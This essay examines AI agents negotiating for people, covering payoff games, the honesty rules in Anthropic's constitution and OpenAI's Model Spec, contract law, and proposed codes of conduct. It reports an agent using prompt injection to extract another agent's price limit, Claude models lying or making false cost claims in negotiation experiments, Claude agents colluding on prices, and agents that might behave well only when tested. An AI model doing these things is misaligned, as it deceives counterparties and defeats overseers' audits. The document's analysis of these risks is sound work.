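A tough agent earns 8 against a mild opponent, while a mild agent would earn 5. Against a tough opponent, a tough agent earns 3 and a mild one earns 2. Each principal therefore prefers a tough agent whatever the other chooses. But if both use tough agents, each gets 3 instead of the 5 they would get if both used mild ones, and their combined earnings drop from 10 to 6 because some deals fail. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule requiring both sides to use mild agents would benefit both.

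Principals who deal with each other often may not need such a rule. Suppose each uses a mild agent until the other switches to a tough one, and then uses a tough one for good. Switching earns 8 once and 3 in every later deal, while staying mild earns 5 every time. If a dollar gained in the next deal is worth d dollars now, staying mild pays if

5/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.6. Two firms that trade every week should meet this condition, but someone selling one desk to a stranger has no next deal to protect.

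Now suppose two tough agents fail to agree so often that each principal averages only 1. A mild agent then does better than a tough one against a tough opponent, earning 2 instead of 1. This is a game of Chicken, in which each principal wants to be the only one with a tough agent. If neither can see the other's choice, then in the symmetric equilibrium each chooses a tough agent three times out of four. Both kinds of agent then earn 2.75 on average, so the principals together get 5.5 of the possible 10.

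Which game the principals are in depends on how often two tough agents reach a deal. If they split the gain evenly whenever they do, each averages 5q, where q is their deal rate. The 3 in the table corresponds to a deal rate of 60%, and the 1 to a rate of 20%. The game changes at 40%, where 5q equals the 2 that a mild agent would earn.

### How often do tough agents deadlock?

The Yale tournament doesn't fit either version, because o3, the toughest model, also closed the most deals, and two o3 agents almost always agreed. The next table treats o3 as the tough agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the mild one, and assumes that each principal buys half the time and sells half the time. It converts the surplus shares from completed deals to a gain of 10:

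| | Second principal uses Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second principal uses o3 |
|---|---|---|
| First principal uses Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0, 5.0 | 2.9, 7.1 |
| First principal uses o3 | 7.1, 2.9 | 5.0, 5.0 |

Each principal still has a reason to switch to o3, but nobody is worse off if everyone does. More deals would probably close, since Flash had the lowest deal rate of any buyer. A ban on tough agents would have helped only the principals who couldn't get such an agent.

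o3 opened with extreme prices but then made large concessions. The GPT-4o agents told to be disagreeable hardly ever reached a deal, so their agreement rate was far below the 40% at which the game turns into Chicken. A rule against refusing to concede might therefore save some deals, though banning high opening prices might save none.

### What Anthropic asked law firms

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had consulted law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The agents might haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service or seek a better salary offer.

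凤凰网's summary of the same report describes the aim as "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic was weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. It had also explored asking users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander likens to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment. The account relies on unnamed sources, so it is evidence only of what the company was considering.

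Lawyers already have a workable rule for when to check with a client. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which US states base their own rules, the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer must pass on each offer unless the client has already said which terms are acceptable. A user could give an agent similar authority in a signed document. The desk's buyer might let the agent accept any price up to $85, require it to ask before accepting a price between $85 and $100, and forbid anything higher. The payment mandates described earlier can enforce the upper limit, but they don't cover how an agent behaves while negotiating.

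It is harder to write a rule for how much agents should distrust each other. In one negotiation that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, an agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, which means planting text that another model may mistake for an instruction. This could get an overly trusting agent to reveal its limit, but an agent that is too suspicious might reject a genuine offer to deliver the desk and lose the extra $20 of surplus.

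### May an agent bluff?

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat them with suspicion if they become adversarial. Claude should treat instructions in another agent's message as information, not as commands, which is a defence against prompt injection. None of this requires an even split, so a Claude agent could take three quarters of the surplus and still comply.

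Claude's honesty standard is stricter than the one for lawyers. In the same document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that Claude should almost never tell an outright lie or set out to mislead anyone it deals with, but that it may keep information to itself. A US lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but the official comment on that rule excludes statements about how much a client values something or what settlement the client would accept, which negotiators expect each other to bluff about.

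Suppose an agent is buying the desk for someone who would pay up to $100:

| What the buyer's agent does | US lawyers' rules | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to reveal its limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| States that its client will not pay more than $80 | Usually tolerated | Probably not allowed |
| Invents a rival offer of $75 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The second row is uncertain because the constitution exempts performative assertions, which both speakers know are not sincere. "$80 is my limit" might qualify if every negotiator knows it may be a bluff. But in the examples that Askell and colleagues give, such as a persuasive essay or a role-play, a user asked for the performance. A seller on the other side of a negotiation has not asked for one and may believe the claim.

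The difference between a bluff and a false statement of fact is also small in practice. In the disclosure experiment, the Claude Sonnet 5 seller falsely said an offer was below its cost, which was closer to a false statement of fact than to a bluff about what it would accept.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Honesty counts against a bluff about the buyer's limit, but care might permit it, because such bluffing is a professional norm among negotiators.

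The two companies also rank their values differently. Anthropic places ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness when they conflict. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and lets users direct the model's work within boundaries the company sets. If a user asks an agent to bluff, an OpenAI agent may therefore be more likely to comply than a Claude agent, though no experiment has compared them on this. A bluff about a limit is a hard case, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

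Other developers have published less on the subject. Google's 2024 guidelines for its Gemini app, for example, mostly list harmful outputs to avoid.

Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in *PieArena*.

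### Whom does an agent's deal bind?

US law already addresses the basic question of whether a contract made by AI agents is valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, in force in 49 states, recognises contracts between two electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A buyer whose agent agrees to pay $105 for the desk would therefore normally owe $105, whatever limit the buyer had set in private. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal and policy frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf did not yet exist, a point that the legal press took up in *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, but this goes too far on the question of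 validity.

Businesses can't easily avoid responsibility for what their agents say. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

In 2024, the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as their own law. Under its default rule, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it. The other party can't rely on an action if they knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

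Singapore's highest court decided a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The majority held that the exchange had no right to do so. They considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, and found that the programmer did not know the other side would be trading by mistake. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its prices in advance.

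These rules deal with highly unusual results. A shop whose agent gives away a games console might be able to get out of the deal, but a buyer who pays $95 for a desk the owner would have sold for $60 has made a valid contract. Most losses in the experiments were of this ordinary kind.

Consumers in the EU and the UK have more protection. They can usually cancel an online purchase of goods from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, so a shopper could return a desk that an agent overpaid for. The right doesn't cover contracts between companies or sales between private individuals, like those in Project Deal, and it doesn't help a consumer whose agent sold something for too little.

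The EU and the UK ban misleading commercial practices, and the UK's regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The usual test is whether a practice would change an average consumer's decision. It is unclear how a court would apply that test if a business misled an agent and no person read the message.

### The case for common rules

Project Deal suggested that users may not notice when their agent bargains poorly. Human intermediaries raise a similar problem, and regulators don't leave customers to solve it themselves. Anthropic's report on Project Swap notes that a US stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest AI agents may need an equivalent certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test of understanding may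 be more useful, since the agents in Project Swap mainly lacked information about their readers.

Trust is another reason. Askell and colleagues argue that Claude is in an "unusually repeated game", because it talks to so many people that one dishonest act can damage trust in all its later conversations. The user who benefits from the lie bears little of that damage. If a lie earns one user $5 but costs 1,000 others a cent each, users as a whole are $5 worse off. A developer therefore has a reason to prevent such lies even when its customers want them. But that reason holds only if counterparts know which model they are dealing with, and current protocols don't require agents to disclose it.

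A common rule could require firms to disclose their use of AI. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the retail experiment, told Stanford HAI that more openness about this would help. Shoppers could then decide whether to send a better agent or negotiate in person. The rule need not require disclosing the exact model, since that could help a seller spot a weak opponent.

In the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna warn that agents can each serve their user faithfully and still produce outcomes that nobody wanted, much as careful drivers produce traffic jams. The first payoff table describes such an outcome. The warning is a reason to study common rules, but the project is still at the planning stage and offers no evidence yet that any particular rule works.

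### The case against

Existing law may be enough. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the US judge Frank Easterbrook argued against inventing a separate body of law for the internet when general rules on contracts and property would do. The same reasoning applies to agents, because a fraudulent claim is still fraud when a model makes it. But many losses would be too small to bring to court. In Project Deal, sellers with a weaker agent lost $2.68 on average. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, even if they discovered the loss, though such losses add up over millions of sales. Fraud law also doesn't cover that loss if the other agent told the truth and bargained better.

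Rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If certifying an agent costs $100,000, a developer whose agent handles 10 million negotiations pays one cent per negotiation, while a newcomer whose agent handles 10,000 pays $10, about half the mean price of an item in Project Deal. A public test that any developer could run at little cost would reduce the problem, but developers could then train their models to pass it.

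A common rule could also help sellers fix prices. Levine and Muthukrishna note that agents that can bargain with each other can also collude at everyone else's expense, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's pricing game. If a code defined a reasonable opening price, competing sellers could all adopt it without communicating. Honesty rules could also help cartels, which are easier to run when members can believe each other's promises. A code should therefore apply to dealings between buyers and sellers and give competing sellers no reason to discuss prices.

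Another problem with common rules is that some negotiators will break them. A 1980 draft of the American Bar Association's rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation, but the association dropped this requirement. In *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980), the law professor James White argued that negotiators work in private, where others rarely catch a lie, so strict rules could put those who obey them at a disadvantage.

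For AI agents, the disadvantage of being honest looks small so far. In *PieArena*, constant lying was associated with about 3 more points of surplus, or $1.20 on the desk. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents in Project Swap scored only 0.02 higher than the more cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains could grow as models become better liars.

The same figures suggest that rules of conduct would have a limited effect. Replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with the more powerful Opus raised the Project Swap score six times as much as ruthless instructions did. A code that made every agent polite and truthful would not change that difference between models. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that strong agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but could widen the gap if mainly the people with the most resources have them. Wider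 access to good models would address that gap more directly than a code would.

A code that requires agents to split the surplus fairly has to define fairness, which takes much more agreement about values than banning invented facts. Levine and Muthukrishna cite a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri, in which people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish an unfair offer. They also point out that sanctions can uphold harmful norms as well as good ones.

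### Checking compliance across borders

Suppose a German company's Claude agent buys parts from a Chinese supplier whose agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. A code of conduct that applied only to developers would miss many agents, because anyone can download some Qwen models and retrain them to bargain differently. A duty on the company that uses the agent would be harder to avoid, and it would fit contract law, which already treats the agent's actions as the company's own.

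The marketplace could test agents with fake customers. If a supplier's agent invents facts in 2% of its negotiations, the marketplace would need about 149 test negotiations for a 95% chance of catching it. An agent that recognised the tests could behave well in them and lie to real customers, so the marketplace would also need to check real negotiations.

Before a deal closes, each side could lodge an encrypted record of its limits, instructions and messages, which an auditor would open only in a dispute. The record would show whether the supplier's agent had any basis for claiming there was a rival buyer. An agent's private reasoning can reveal even more, as the Sonnet 5 seller's notes did. But companies would have to let an auditor, perhaps in another country, see valuable secrets, and a dishonest company could lodge false instructions.

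An AI auditor could read far more of these records than people could, but its verdicts might be inconsistent. Levine and Muthukrishna report a 2026 test by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. Ordinary software can check some rules more reliably. For example, a marketplace could require an agent that mentions a rival offer to attach a signed copy of it, and block the message if the copy is missing.

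Someone also has to punish violations, which usually burdens the punisher, as Levine and Muthukrishna stress. A marketplace could pay for enforcement from its fees and write the code into its terms, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce arbitration awards made abroad. Arbitration would suit the German company and its supplier better than a consumer with a $5 complaint, who has more use for the marketplace's power to refund the money and suspend the seller. Suspension works only if the marketplace verifies who its sellers are, because a banned seller could otherwise return the same day with a new account and another model.
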